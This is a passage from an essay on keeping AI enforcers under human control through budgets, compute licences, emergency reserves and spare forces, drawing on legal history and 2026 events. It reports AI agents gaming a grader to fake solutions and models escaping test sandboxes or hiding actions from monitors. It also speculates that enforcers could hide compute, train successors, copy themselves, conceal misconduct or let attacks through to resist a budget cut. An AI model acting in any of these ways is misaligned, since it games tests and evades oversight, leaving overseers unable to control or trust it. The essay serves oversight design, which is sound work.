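The simplest remedy is a rule that everything the enforcers earn or receive goes to the treasury. Since 1849, American law has applied such a rule to officials who receive money for the government. The rule removes the operator's reason to seek income openly, though it gives a dishonest operator a reason to hide what it gets, as the Chinese units did.

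The rule should also cover captured property. An enforcer that shuts down a rogue AI system will often find chips, accounts and passwords the system was using. Many American police departments keep a share of the property they confiscate, which gives them a reason to confiscate more. An enforcer that kept the chips it captured would grow with every raid and would report that growth as success.

A ban on ownership goes further, since the enforcers could then hold no accounts, chips or shares, which also rules out organising them as A-corps. A bank can close an account, but Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet in the same way, because whoever has the keys controls the money. The practical place to enforce the ban is therefore wherever the money buys compute. The ban also has to cover people who hold property on the enforcers' behalf, or the operator's staff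 could hold it for them, as relatives did for the Chinese officers.

To enforce the ban, sellers of compute need to know who is buying. Hyperdimensional would let people speak anonymously online but not rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated purchases. Registering buyers should make it hard to hide 330 chips, but a single copy of an enforcer might need only eight, which would be much harder to find among the world's rented chips. Registration can therefore keep enforcers from running at scale outside the budget, but it can't guarantee that no copy survives there. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that centralised control of any kind makes independent agents rarer without eliminating them, because agents can spread across providers and countries.

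The budget holder needs staff and tools separate from the enforcers' to monitor the register. Enforcers would be the natural choice because they already search for unregistered AI systems, but they can't be trusted to identify themselves on the register.

That staff could also audit the enforcers' work against their compute. If the enforcers produce more analysis than the granted chips could support, the extra must have come from another source. If they produce much less, they may be selling the unused compute or using it to train a successor. This comparison would miss a hidden supply that the enforcers used only for their own purposes, and staff could mistake a more efficient model for cheating, so physical inspection would still matter. China's government sent four teams of thirty inspectors to the larger military units in December 1998, and some businesses remained undiscovered the following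 year.

Some enforcers might report the others, but that helps only if somebody reads the reports. In a Google DeepMind experiment that Clark summarises, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems until one found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the group had falsely "solved" the remaining 34 problems. About a quarter of the agents refused to cheat or protested, and several sent complaints to the organisers, but nobody was monitoring the channel at the time.

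### Enforcers beyond human reach

All of these remedies need someone who can reach the machines, but Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers enforcers that nobody could reach. It proposes that every probe sent to settle another star system carry a superintelligent enforcer to stop the colonists from seizing others' property, destroying the universe or creating suffering on a vast scale. Each system would need its own enforcer because punishment from a distance would come far too late, perhaps by millions of years.

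A budget held on Earth could not work for an enforcer in another star system. A request for a new licence from even the nearest star would take more than four years to arrive, and the reply would take just as long, so the enforcer would have to run on local energy. The colonists couldn't control its budget either, because Forethought wants the enforcer to be stronger than anyone in the colony and able to inspect how they use their compute. It might also collect taxes, though Forethought qualifies this with "maybe".

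Two controls would remain after launch. Legitimate authorities could send changes to the enforcers' rules, and the enforcers could switch themselves off once every reachable star system had settlers and the galaxies had drifted out of contact. The switch-off resembles an expiring grant, except that the enforcers would have to carry it out themselves. Forethought acknowledges that a bug in identical enforcers would endanger every colony, but that making them different raises the chance that one is faulty. It would delay the probes until people had thought carefully about the rules, and would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the enforcers would do nothing beyond their narrow task.

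The problem is milder for an enforcer on a warship or in another country's data centre, since each licence would need to last only until a courier could bring the next one.

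## Budget control during emergencies

Enforcers with no outside income can still end up with more than their original grant if somebody declares an emergency. An attack may come before a legislature can meet, so some compute has to be available without a vote. Once people are in danger, a legislator who votes against more compute risks being blamed for whatever happens next. Arrangements that people accept in a crisis can also outlast it. Armies create the same pressures, and the United States has dealt with them often enough that its legal history gives some idea of which limits hold.

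### Whether emergency powers outlast emergencies

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued that government grows quickly in a crisis and never fully shrinks back, which he called a ratchet effect. According to Econlib, his main cases are the two world wars and the Great Depression.

The evidence on whether crises enlarge government is mixed. Young and Bologna (2016), in *Crises and Government*, compared 70 countries between 1966 and 2010 and found that the effects of crises on government over five and ten years were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. *Crises and government* (2018) links currency crises to larger government, and the increase is bigger after ten years than after five, which fits a ratchet. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Bet On It's *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered*, objected that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still has one of the largest governments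 in the developed world. The statistical studies rely mainly on financial crises, so they are a weak test of a theory built largely on wars.

Evidence about legal powers is more relevant to AI enforcers, and the ratchet looks stronger there. In 1973 a US Senate committee found four national emergencies still in force. According to the Cato Institute, President Roosevelt had declared one over the banks in 1933 and President Truman another during the Korean War. Congress responded in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act, which ended the existing emergencies and made new ones expire after a year.

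The expiry date does little, however, because the president benefits from the emergency's powers and can renew it alone by publishing a notice and telling Congress. More than fifty emergencies were in force by May 2025, and presidents had been renewing some of them for decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Diverting Military Construction Funds During a National Emergency* (2025). The act requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency, but Congress has not routinely done so. Ending one against the president's wishes would probably require two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

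### Debts before appropriations

The Feed and Forage Act of 1861 lets the American military sign contracts for clothing, food, fuel, quarters, transport and medical supplies before Congress has provided the money. The contracts may cover only the needs of the current year, and the defence secretary must tell Congress immediately when the military uses this power and then report every quarter. The military can't pay the suppliers until Congress appropriates the funds.

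In 1990 the military took on $1.6 billion of debt this way as it sent forces to the Gulf. It invoked the act again right after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Congress passed a spending law before the Pentagon had used it, which shows that legislatures can sometimes act quickly enough in an emergency.

In 2006 Congressman Dennis Kucinich argued that a president could use the act to continue the Iraq War even if Congress refused to fund it. Others replied that a power meant to cover a delay in funding can't override a refusal to fund. Legislators who set up an emergency reserve for enforcers should specify in advance that it can't be used once they have voted a grant down.

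In an emergency, a cloud company could supply AI enforcers with chips on credit and be paid only if the legislature later approved. The company would have a reason to ask whether the emergency was real. But if the legislature refused to pay, the company would lose the money, and the enforcers would already have used the compute. Legislators would be reluctant to bankrupt a supplier that had helped in a crisis, so they would probably pay.

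### The border wall money

In 2019 Congress rejected President Trump's demand for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, according to *Sierra Club v. Trump*, the ACLU's account of the resulting lawsuit from the plaintiffs' side. Trump declared a national emergency and took money from the defence budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Funding for Border Barriers* lists $2.5 billion taken under an ordinary law on fighting drug trafficking and $3.6 billion under section 2808, an emergency power.

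Section 2808 applies when the president declares an emergency that "requires use of the armed forces". The defence secretary may then spend money that Congress granted for particular military buildings on other construction that the forces need. The Pentagon put off 127 projects to pay for 11 sections of barrier.

Lower courts blocked some of the work, but the Supreme Court lifted their orders in July 2019 while the case continued. By September the Pentagon had committed $1.9 billion of the drug-trafficking money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Funding for Southwest Border Barriers*. In October 2020 the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled in *Sierra Club v. Trump* that section 2808 did not authorise the barriers, because they were not military construction and the armed forces did not need them. Two months later another appeals court threw out a similar case from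 Texas for lack of jurisdiction, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

The Supreme Court agreed to review the Ninth Circuit's decision, but President Biden ended the emergency in 2021 before the Court ruled. The justices then vacated the decision, and the parties settled in 2023, leaving the legal question unresolved after four years of litigation.

In 2021 Congress limited spending under section 2808 to $500 million per emergency, or $100 million if all the construction is in the United States. The 2019 transfer of $3.6 billion was 36 times the domestic limit. The limit applied when Trump declared a new border emergency in January 2025 and invoked section 2808 again. A judge can enforce a dollar limit much more easily than the requirement that a wall be "necessary" to support soldiers, which is a hard question on which courts usually defer to the military.

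### Paying the troops in 2025

The government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 left 1.3 million active-duty troops without funding for their next paycheck. On 11 October Trump told the Pentagon to pay them anyway, and officials identified $8 billion in unspent research funds. Congress had granted that money for two years, so it had not expired. The Pentagon used $6.5 billion of it in mid-October, according to the investor site Barchart. For the 31 October payday, Bloomberg Government's *Troops Expected to Receive Next Paycheck Despite Shutdown* (2025) reported a plan to combine more research money with $2.5 billion from that summer's tax-and-spending law and $1.4 billion from the Navy's shipbuilding account.

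The Pentagon entered the shutdown with $382.4 billion in unspent money from earlier laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). Because the Pentagon had that much in other accounts, the annual vote on military pay gave Congress little control over the department.

Kogan (2025), who advised the Biden administration on its budget, argues in *How Trump Violated the Law to Pay the Military* that the payments were illegal. He compares an appropriation to a credit card that expires on a set date and works only in certain shops. The money for military pay had expired on 30 September, and the research money was still available but only for research. Moving research money to the pay account wouldn't have helped, because transferred money takes on the expiry date of the account it enters. The administration therefore spent research money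 directly on salaries. It had ordered the Pentagon to use funds with a "reasonable, logical relationship" to military pay, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Orders Pentagon to Pay Troops Despite Shutdown* (2025).

Congress had a lawful way to pay the troops in 2025. It had passed a law to do so on the eve of the 2013 shutdown, and a similar bill was waiting in the House. But the speaker had sent the House home on 19 September and still hadn't recalled it five weeks later.

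Hardly anyone was able or willing to challenge the payments. Roll Call's *Trump directs Pentagon to shift funds to make payroll for troops* (2025) called it unlikely that critics would sue to stop soldiers being paid, and private parties usually can't sue under the Antideficiency Act, the law against spending money Congress hasn't granted. Deliberately violating the act is a crime, but Kogan says prosecutors have never charged anyone. The White House cited similar actions by earlier presidents. Kogan replies that in three of the four cases since the act became law, Congress had to approve the spending afterwards, which suggests it wasn't legal at the time.

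In March 2026, within six months of using the workaround to pay soldiers, Trump used almost the same formula to pay airport security officers during a later shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. The money had to have a "reasonable and logical nexus" to their work, according to a memorandum quoted in View from the Wing's *Trump Orders TSA Paid Without Congress*.

The operator of a force of enforcers could do the same. Suppose a grant for monitoring has run out, but the operator still has chip-hours meant for testing a new model, and criminals are attacking a hospital. Few people would sue to stop the operator from using those hours to defend the hospital. The operator could then cite that precedent for causes that are harder to justify. The safest remedy is to leave the operator few unspent hours, since a rule about what they are for will come under the most pressure when breaking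 it is popular.

### Who declares the emergency

A fast attack could do its damage in minutes, so the enforcers need some extra compute before any human has checked the threat. But the alarm will usually come from the enforcers themselves, who may exaggerate the threat. If their alarm also releases the compute, they can set their own budget.

The first release of extra compute could be small. Suppose the 1,000-chip force that guards the banks may run at ten times its usual rate for one hour after raising an alarm itself. That would take 9,000 extra chip-hours, or 1.25% of a normal month's supply. Within the hour, a human duty officer would have to confirm the emergency using evidence from outside the force, such as the banks' own security logs. If the officer did nothing, the extra compute would stop.

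Under American law, some funds are exempt from the usual spending limits only if both Congress and the president designate them as emergency money. In March 2025 Trump designated only part of one package. Kogan argues that the law required him to designate all of it or none, that his partial designation therefore cancelled the whole package, and that agencies illegally spent part of it anyway. Requiring two signatures on paper is therefore a weaker check than requiring them on a chip licence, which the chip itself would verify.

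The purse-holder also needs to review how the enforcers used the extra compute. In the wall case, the Ninth Circuit accepted Trump's declaration that the emergency required the armed forces, but it still examined whether the barriers served the armed forces. After each release, auditors could similarly check that the enforcers had used the extra compute hours on the threatened banks. That is easier than second-guessing an official's judgment of the danger.

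A rogue AI that knew how the reserve worked might try to use it up with a noisy attack on one bank, then begin the real attack on another. The duty officer should therefore be able to release only part of the reserve at a time.

### Four ways to limit emergency compute

A capped reserve is a fixed number of chip-hours that officials can release without a vote. The cap limits the damage from a false alarm, and the amount used is easy to check. It is the only one of the four limits that still works when the budget holder is frightened or absent, but someone has to choose the cap before anyone knows how large the attack will be.

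Automatic expiry puts a time limit on the emergency. It works if someone other than the operator has to approve each renewal, a requirement the National Emergencies Act lacks. Without a cap on compute, though, enforcers could use an enormous amount before the deadline, and could even train a successor.

Approval after the fact lets the operator act first and answer for the decision later. This suits an unforeseen attack. But a legislature can't take back compute that the enforcers have already used, and it rarely punishes people who broke the rules for a popular cause. Bismarck got his indemnity law after a military victory. If the operator expects forgiveness, the later vote restrains it only when the emergency turns out to be false.

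The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder to renew over time. After a major terrorist attack, the government could act alone for a short period. It would then need the legislature's approval to continue, and each extension would need a larger majority than the last. Eventually a small minority could end the emergency by voting against an extension, so the government would have an incentive to return to normal law before it lost a vote.

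Suppose the successive majorities required were 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The Senate vote that ended the 2025 shutdown was 60 to 40, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). An emergency with that much support would pass the second step and fail the third. With the House's level of support, 222 to 209, it would fail the second. Rising majorities are meant to guard against repeated renewals like those in France, where a state of emergency declared for an initial 12 days after the Paris attacks of November 2015 lasted until 2017.

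Rising supermajority requirements do little at the start of an emergency, when fear can produce a majority of any size. They also give a minority a lot of power during a long, genuine emergency. A party with a fifth of the legislature could demand something unrelated in return for its votes to keep the banks safe. For enforcers, the time between votes would have to be days or weeks, because a force that can copy itself could change a great deal in two months.

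These limits can be combined. A capped reserve could cover the first days, an expiry date could force a vote, and each extension could require a larger majority than the last. Approval after the fact would then be needed only if an official had exceeded the cap.

### A reserve of 25%

In a 30-day month, the 1,000 chips guarding the banks use 720,000 chip-hours. A reserve of 25% adds 180,000. If an attack doubles the work, the enforcers need another 24,000 chip-hours a day, so the reserve lasts 7.5 days. If demand is m times normal, the reserve lasts 7.5 ÷ (m − 1) days.

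| Demand compared with normal | Chips needed | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1,500 | 15 days |
| 2 times | 2,000 | 7.5 days |
| 3 times | 3,000 | 3 days 18 hours |
| 5 times | 5,000 | 45 hours |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 20 hours |

The enforcers can use the reserve hours only if chips are available. The original 1,000 chips already run day and night, so doubling the force requires another 1,000 immediately. Keeping those idle at $2 per chip-hour would cost $1.44 million a month, as much as running the ordinary force. Contracting with a cloud provider for chips whose normal work it can interrupt would be cheaper, at $360,000 if the enforcers use the whole reserve.

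Suppose the attack is real, starts on the first of the month and keeps demand doubled for 12 days. The reserve runs out halfway through the eighth day. If nobody has approved more by then, the force drops back to 1,000 chips when it needs 2,000. For the next four and a half days, it can protect half the banks properly or all of them badly. The banks could disconnect their most exposed systems, which would keep the attackers out but close some services to customers.

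The enforcers could avoid this gap by borrowing from the rest of the month's grant. They would then have enough compute for the whole attack and run out four and a half days before the end of the month, giving the purse-holder another 18 days to vote. But borrowing would also let an operator spend the grant early on purpose, then ask the purse-holder to choose between more money and no protection. Borrowing should therefore require a signature from an official outside the force.

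The reserve is also dangerous if the enforcers turn on their funders, because 180,000 stored chip-hours would keep all 1,000 chips running for seven and a half days after the grant ended. If the chips held only the licences for the first few hours, the office that issues licences could withhold the rest. An attack that cut off that office would then make most of the reserve unusable, so couriers would need a way to deliver the remaining licences.

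Higgs's ratchet could also apply to the size of the regular grant. If enforcers used the whole reserve every month and each year's grant matched the previous year's total use, the grant would grow by 25% a year and nearly double in three years. The purse-holder should exclude emergency use when it calculates the next grant. It should also require a vote to refill the reserve, at least after the second withdrawal in a year.

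### The case against any hard cap

Critics could argue that a cap limits only the defenders, since a rogue AI running on stolen chips has no budget. If legislators debate the reserve in public, as Hamilton wanted for armies, the attacker learns how long it must keep going before the defence weakens. Spending too little also looks worse than spending too much. The budget-holder can correct overspending next quarter, but an AI that takes control of a country's power grid or copies itself across the world may be impossible to remove. A frightened legislature might also ignore the cap, just as Hamilton expected peacetime bans on armies to be ignored.

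This argument is right about a cap on total compute. No legislature should promise to stop defending its banks in every case once 900,000 chip-hours have been used. But a cap can limit just the compute that enforcers get without a human decision, leaving people free to grant more at any time. When the reserve runs out, the force returns to its normal size and keeps working.

The claim about lopsided losses is less convincing, because overspending on enforcers may not be correctable either. A force that could expand without limit whenever it reported an attack might become too strong for anyone to cut back, and a false report would be enough to trigger the expansion. People would then have lost control to the enforcers that were supposed to protect it.

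The reply depends on whether someone can decide in time. Congress acted quickly in 2001, but in 2025 the House was away for weeks while a bill to pay the troops waited. Whoever holds the budget should work out how long a decision takes and set the reserve to last that long. If decisions take ten days, the reserve must equal a third of a month's normal compute to cover a doubling of demand. If a standing panel could meet within two days, less than 7% would be enough, though covering a tenfold rise for those two days would still take 60%.

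Some attacks will require more than any reserve that seems reasonable beforehand. A named official could be allowed to release more for up to three days, with a vote to follow whether or not the official asks for one. The official would have to sign personally, and the law would specify a penalty for a release that the evidence didn't justify. American experience with the Antideficiency Act suggests that prosecutors might never seek that penalty. Even so, a human would have to take responsibility for each increase, and the enforcers could not authorize one themselves.

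## When people cannot do without their enforcers

A legislature that has capped its enforcers' emergency compute may still be unable to refuse their ordinary grant. The threat to withdraw funds works only if withdrawing them would harm people less than tolerating the misconduct. When it would harm them more, the enforcers are indispensable, and everyone knows that the legislature will renew the grant when it expires each quarter.

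### When a cut is worth making

Suppose inspectors suspect that the enforcers guarding a country's banks are abusing their access. The purse-holder has to weigh the harm the enforcers might do against the cost of going without them. Let p be the probability of serious misconduct and H the harm it would do. Let L be the loss from each month without enforcers, and T the number of months needed to get a replacement working. The purse-holder should cut when

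p × H > L × T

If keeping the enforcers funded risks a harm of 100, going without them causes a loss of 20 a month, and replacing them takes three months, then cutting their budget causes a loss of 60. The budget holder therefore needs to be more than 60% sure that the harm would otherwise occur before making the cut.

| Loss per month | Months to replace | Cost of a cut | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
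| 20 | 3 | 60 | more than 60% |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | more than 20% |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | more than 40% |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | no certainty is enough |

In the last row, a legislature would keep enforcers it had caught in misconduct. Even in the first row, it would tolerate any proven misconduct that did less than 60 units of harm. The loss a cut would cause is therefore also the amount of harm the enforcers can do without losing their funding.

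Even accurate inspectors can fail to meet a bar of 60% certainty. If ten of 100 enforcer forces misbehave and inspectors judge 90% of cases correctly, they would accuse nine of the ten guilty forces and nine of the ninety honest ones, so only half of the accusations would be correct. That 50% certainty is enough to justify a cut if a spare force is ready in a month, but not if a replacement takes three. A second, independent inspection that agreed with the first would raise the certainty to 90%, but the misconduct could continue while the inspectors worked.

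The rule leaves out the chance that the replacement will misbehave too, which is considerable if it comes from the same lineage. It also assumes that people weigh both harms equally. If the feared harm were the enforcers taking over the whole country, perhaps 1,000 on this scale, a cut with a harm of 60 would make sense at any certainty above 6%. Legislators would probably want far more certainty, because a cut does harm at once and the takeover is only an inspector's forecast.

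### Why the cost of a cut grows

A new force of AI enforcers is easy to give up, because the people who did the work before are still around. After a few years those people have retired or moved on, and nobody has trained successors. Banks have built their own systems around the enforcers' alerts and credentials, so any replacement has to work with those systems. The attackers still active are the ones who learned to get past AI defenders, and a human team would be using methods from before the enforcers arrived.

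Fading skills and adapting attackers raise the monthly loss, while the systems built around the enforcers lengthen the replacement time. The rule multiplies the two, so the total loss from a cut rises faster than either. Suppose being without a new force would cause a loss of 10 a month, replacing it would take one month, and both figures double every two years. The certainty needed for a cut starts at 10%, reaches 40% after two years and passes 100% after about three years and four months, even though no one would have decided to make the enforcers permanent.

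Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe the same drift across whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to run. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. A government can't antagonise its security forces too much, and individual officers can refuse to act. If AI systems do the policing, both restraints weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

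A legislature that controls the budget answers to voters partly because the state needs them. AI police would make the state need voters less, so the public could find it harder to make the legislature cut off the enforcers' funding, even if the legislature still had the power to do so.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to start losing skills before AI takes over the work. Once people believe that AI will take over a task, neither firms nor workers want to pay for training in it, which makes the takeover more likely. They consider limits on AI influence mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A budget that people can withdraw is such a limit, so it would be easiest to keep in its early years, when the enforcers matter least.

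Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without much opposition. In his view, people would notice, organise and fight back, and this would change or reverse the course of events. An enforcer scandal could make voters angry enough to accept a cut that hurts them. But anger wouldn't bring a replacement sooner, and two of the social mechanisms Jedlička lists, lock-in and attachment to AI, would favour the enforcers.

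*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply published online, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, and that an AI that shared their aims might do better. It also guesses that these gradual risks are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and suggests that people could perhaps deal with gradual problems as they appear. These risks are hard to separate in the case of enforcers, because people who can't do without their AI police are exposed both to whoever controls the police and to the police themselves. Dealing with problems as they appear works only if they appear before people depend too heavily on the enforcers to cut their budget, which in the example above leaves a little over three years.

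A stronger point is that dependence would matter much less if people could verify that their enforcers shared their aims. But a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, replying in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts, though he is not certain, that aligned AI representatives would necessarily solve collective problems such as arms races. Countries whose enforcers protect them from one another could each be afraid to stand theirs down first.

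### The Janissaries

The Ottoman sultans had this problem with their infantry, the Janissaries. The treasury paid them, but by the seventeenth century they were strong enough to depose a sultan. In 1622 they overthrew and killed Osman II, amid rumours that he planned to raise a different army. Selim III did raise one in the 1790s, trained in European methods and funded by its own treasury. In 1807 auxiliary troops and Janissaries revolted, forced him to disband it, and then deposed him.

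Mahmud II became sultan the following year and waited until 1826 to challenge the Janissaries. By then he had a loyal artillery corps and the support of leading clerics. When he announced a new drilled corps, the Janissaries mutinied, and his gunners shelled their barracks. He abolished the Janissaries within days.

Mahmud had only part of a replacement for the Janissaries when he abolished them. His artillery could defeat them in Istanbul, but the army that would take their place against foreign enemies was still mostly a plan. Russia declared war in 1828, and the Ottomans had to accept its terms the next year. The half-built army was one of several reasons for the defeat.

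Like Mahmud, anyone cutting off AI enforcers needs a way to stop the old force and something to do its work afterwards. Expiring chip licences would be a far less violent way to stop it than his, but they would not provide a replacement.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute shows how long replacing an AI system can take, though it doesn't concern AI enforcers. The US military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mostly to analyse intelligence and write software. Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

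The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and in early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes the order that followed. It gave commanders 180 days to remove the technology, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and allowed exemptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative".

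Users resisted, some by delaying and others by preparing to switch back once the dispute ended. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Part of the difficulty was that prompts and workflows in the Maven Smart System, the contractor Palantir's platform for military intelligence analysis and targeting, depended on Anthropic's coding tool. The head of another contractor told Military Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

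The Pentagon was faster than that but still missed its deadline. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, a little over seven months after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's sources said Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

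Accounts of how much harm the switch did depend on who gives them. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change hadn't hampered operations, and notes that Palantir is a Pentagon supplier. In an October court filing, 17 former national security officials argued that excluding Anthropic could weaken the country. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, which is the part of the dispute closest to enforcement.

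If replacement takes seven months and the harm is 100, the rule is never to cut when the loss from going without is more than about 14 a month. The Pentagon avoided most of that loss because it kept using Claude, even in a war, while it installed the alternatives.

A purse-holder could phase out enforcers in the same way if the misconduct were slow. Suppose the harm of 100 builds up evenly over ten months. A three-month phase-out would prevent 70 of it while keeping the banks guarded. An immediate cut would prevent all 100 but cause 60 of harm by leaving the banks unguarded. If the enforcers could do all the harm in a week, a phase-out would prevent none of it. Phasing out therefore suits enforcers caught reading customers' records much better than enforcers suspected of planning an attack, who might also act sooner once they knew they were being replaced.

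The courts have split over the designation, which rested on two laws. In August a California court found the designation under one law invalid and an unconstitutional punishment for Anthropic's public statements, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The full court had not decided by 20 November.

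According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals panel accepted that Claude was a risk, whatever Anthropic intended, because Claude had refused some requests and might refuse others during an operation. The Pentagon gave up an AI system it relied on because the system came with limits on its use. A government could withdraw its enforcers' grant for the same reason.

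### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice paused work on its most advanced models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

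This is decent evidence that a company can stop valuable systems on short notice. None of them were enforcers, though, and stopping them mainly delayed research. No attacker was waiting for OpenAI to stop training, and the company chose when to stop and restart.

OpenAI needed AI to test its repaired defences before it could end its pause. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found ways for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A purse-holder that stopped its enforcers might likewise need a capable AI to judge whether restarting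 them was safe, and the enforcers it had just stopped would be a poor choice.

### Keeping a cut affordable

Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, and the Pentagon has since signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. A second supplier of enforcers shortens the replacement time only if it is already certified and connected to the banks, and preferably already doing some live work. The purse-holder pays for all of that twice. Attackers also gain another way in, because a second company's systems hold credentials to the banks' networks.

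The purse-holder may also need spare chips, since it couldn't trust the machines a disgraced force had used until somebody had inspected them. If two suppliers share work that takes 1,000 chips, each needs access to 1,000 in case the other is lost, which means 1,000 extra. With five suppliers, each would need 250 instead of its usual 200, or 250 extra in all. At $2 per chip-hour, keeping the extra chips idle would cost $1.44 million a month with two suppliers and $360,000 with five. Using five saves money only if the difference exceeds the cost of three more sets of connections and inspections.

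A spare is hard to justify on its direct savings. Suppose going undefended costs 40 a month, a replacement takes three months, and serious misconduct has a 5% chance each year. Without a spare, the purse-holder never cuts and loses 5 a year on average. With a spare that can be ready in a month, it can cut once it is certain of misconduct. This costs 40 each time, or 2 a year on average. The spare therefore saves 3 a year, about what two days without enforcers would cost. The better reason to keep one is that operators who know a cut is possible have more reason to prevent misconduct. That benefit never appears in the accounts, so a finance ministry is likely to cancel the spare after a few quiet years.

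Trial withdrawals are cheaper. The purse-holder could switch off the enforcers at a tenth of the banks for one day each quarter, which would cost less than 0.3 a year if a full month without enforcers costs 20. The trials would uncover hidden dependencies like Maven's prompts and let the purse-holder estimate the monthly loss itself instead of relying on the operator's estimate. The purse-holder should keep the dates secret from criminals, and from the enforcers if it can.

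One-day trials will make going without enforcers look easier than it is, because staff can put off difficult work for a day and attackers may not notice the gap. An occasional trial of a week or more at a few banks would give a better estimate. Those banks would want compensation for the risk, and a serious theft during a trial might end the programme.

A human team would lower the monthly loss instead of the replacement time. Fifty analysts at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, more than half the $17.5 million it costs to rent the 1,000 chips. If they could reduce the loss from 20 a month to 10, the certainty needed for a cut would fall from 60% to 30%, or to 10% with a spare ready in a month. It is doubtful that they could do this against attacks that move at machine speed. They might be most useful for quickly disconnecting the most exposed systems and keeping the rest running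 by hand.

The team would need real cases to keep the skills it exists to preserve. The purse-holder could send it one incident in twenty to handle without the enforcers, and accept that some of those would go worse. The purse-holder would also have to offer long contracts, since few people will train for a job they expect AI to take. In ordinary months the analysts could inspect the enforcers' reports, which would spread the cost of the team and help the purse-holder judge which enforcers to cut.

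## Whether enforcers would resist a cut

A spare force and a team of analysts can fill in for an old force whose budget is cut, but they can't make it accept the cut. Political scientists call this problem the guardianship dilemma. A force strong enough to protect its masters is also strong enough to overthrow them. Rulers who keep their armies weak are safe from them but exposed to other enemies. According to figures cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015), coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

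AI enforcers could resist a budget cut without seizing a government. They might copy themselves to machines the grant doesn't cover, hide the misconduct that prompted the cut, or let an attack through to remind people why they need protection.

### Paying soldiers to obey

Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, work out how much a ruler has to pay soldiers to keep them from staging a coup. Soldiers who try one lose their current pay. If they succeed, they take the state's revenue for good, and if they fail, they become ordinary workers. Let q be the chance of success, M a soldier's income under military rule, C an ordinary worker's income, and d the value of next year's income relative to this year's. A government that will go on employing the army must pay each soldier at least

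d × (qM + (1 − q)C)

every year. A new democracy that will disband the army next year has to pay, in that one year,

d/(1 − d) × q × (M − C)

Suppose the discount factor d is 0.9, a coup has a 10% chance of succeeding, and a soldier would get 10 a year under military rule and 1 a year from ordinary work. The first government, whose promises soldiers believe, can buy obedience for 1.71 a year. The second has to pay 8.1 at once, because soldiers don't believe its promises about later years. Both sides would be better off if soldiers did believe them. Once the chance of a successful coup passes about 12%, the second government can't raise enough money to prevent one.

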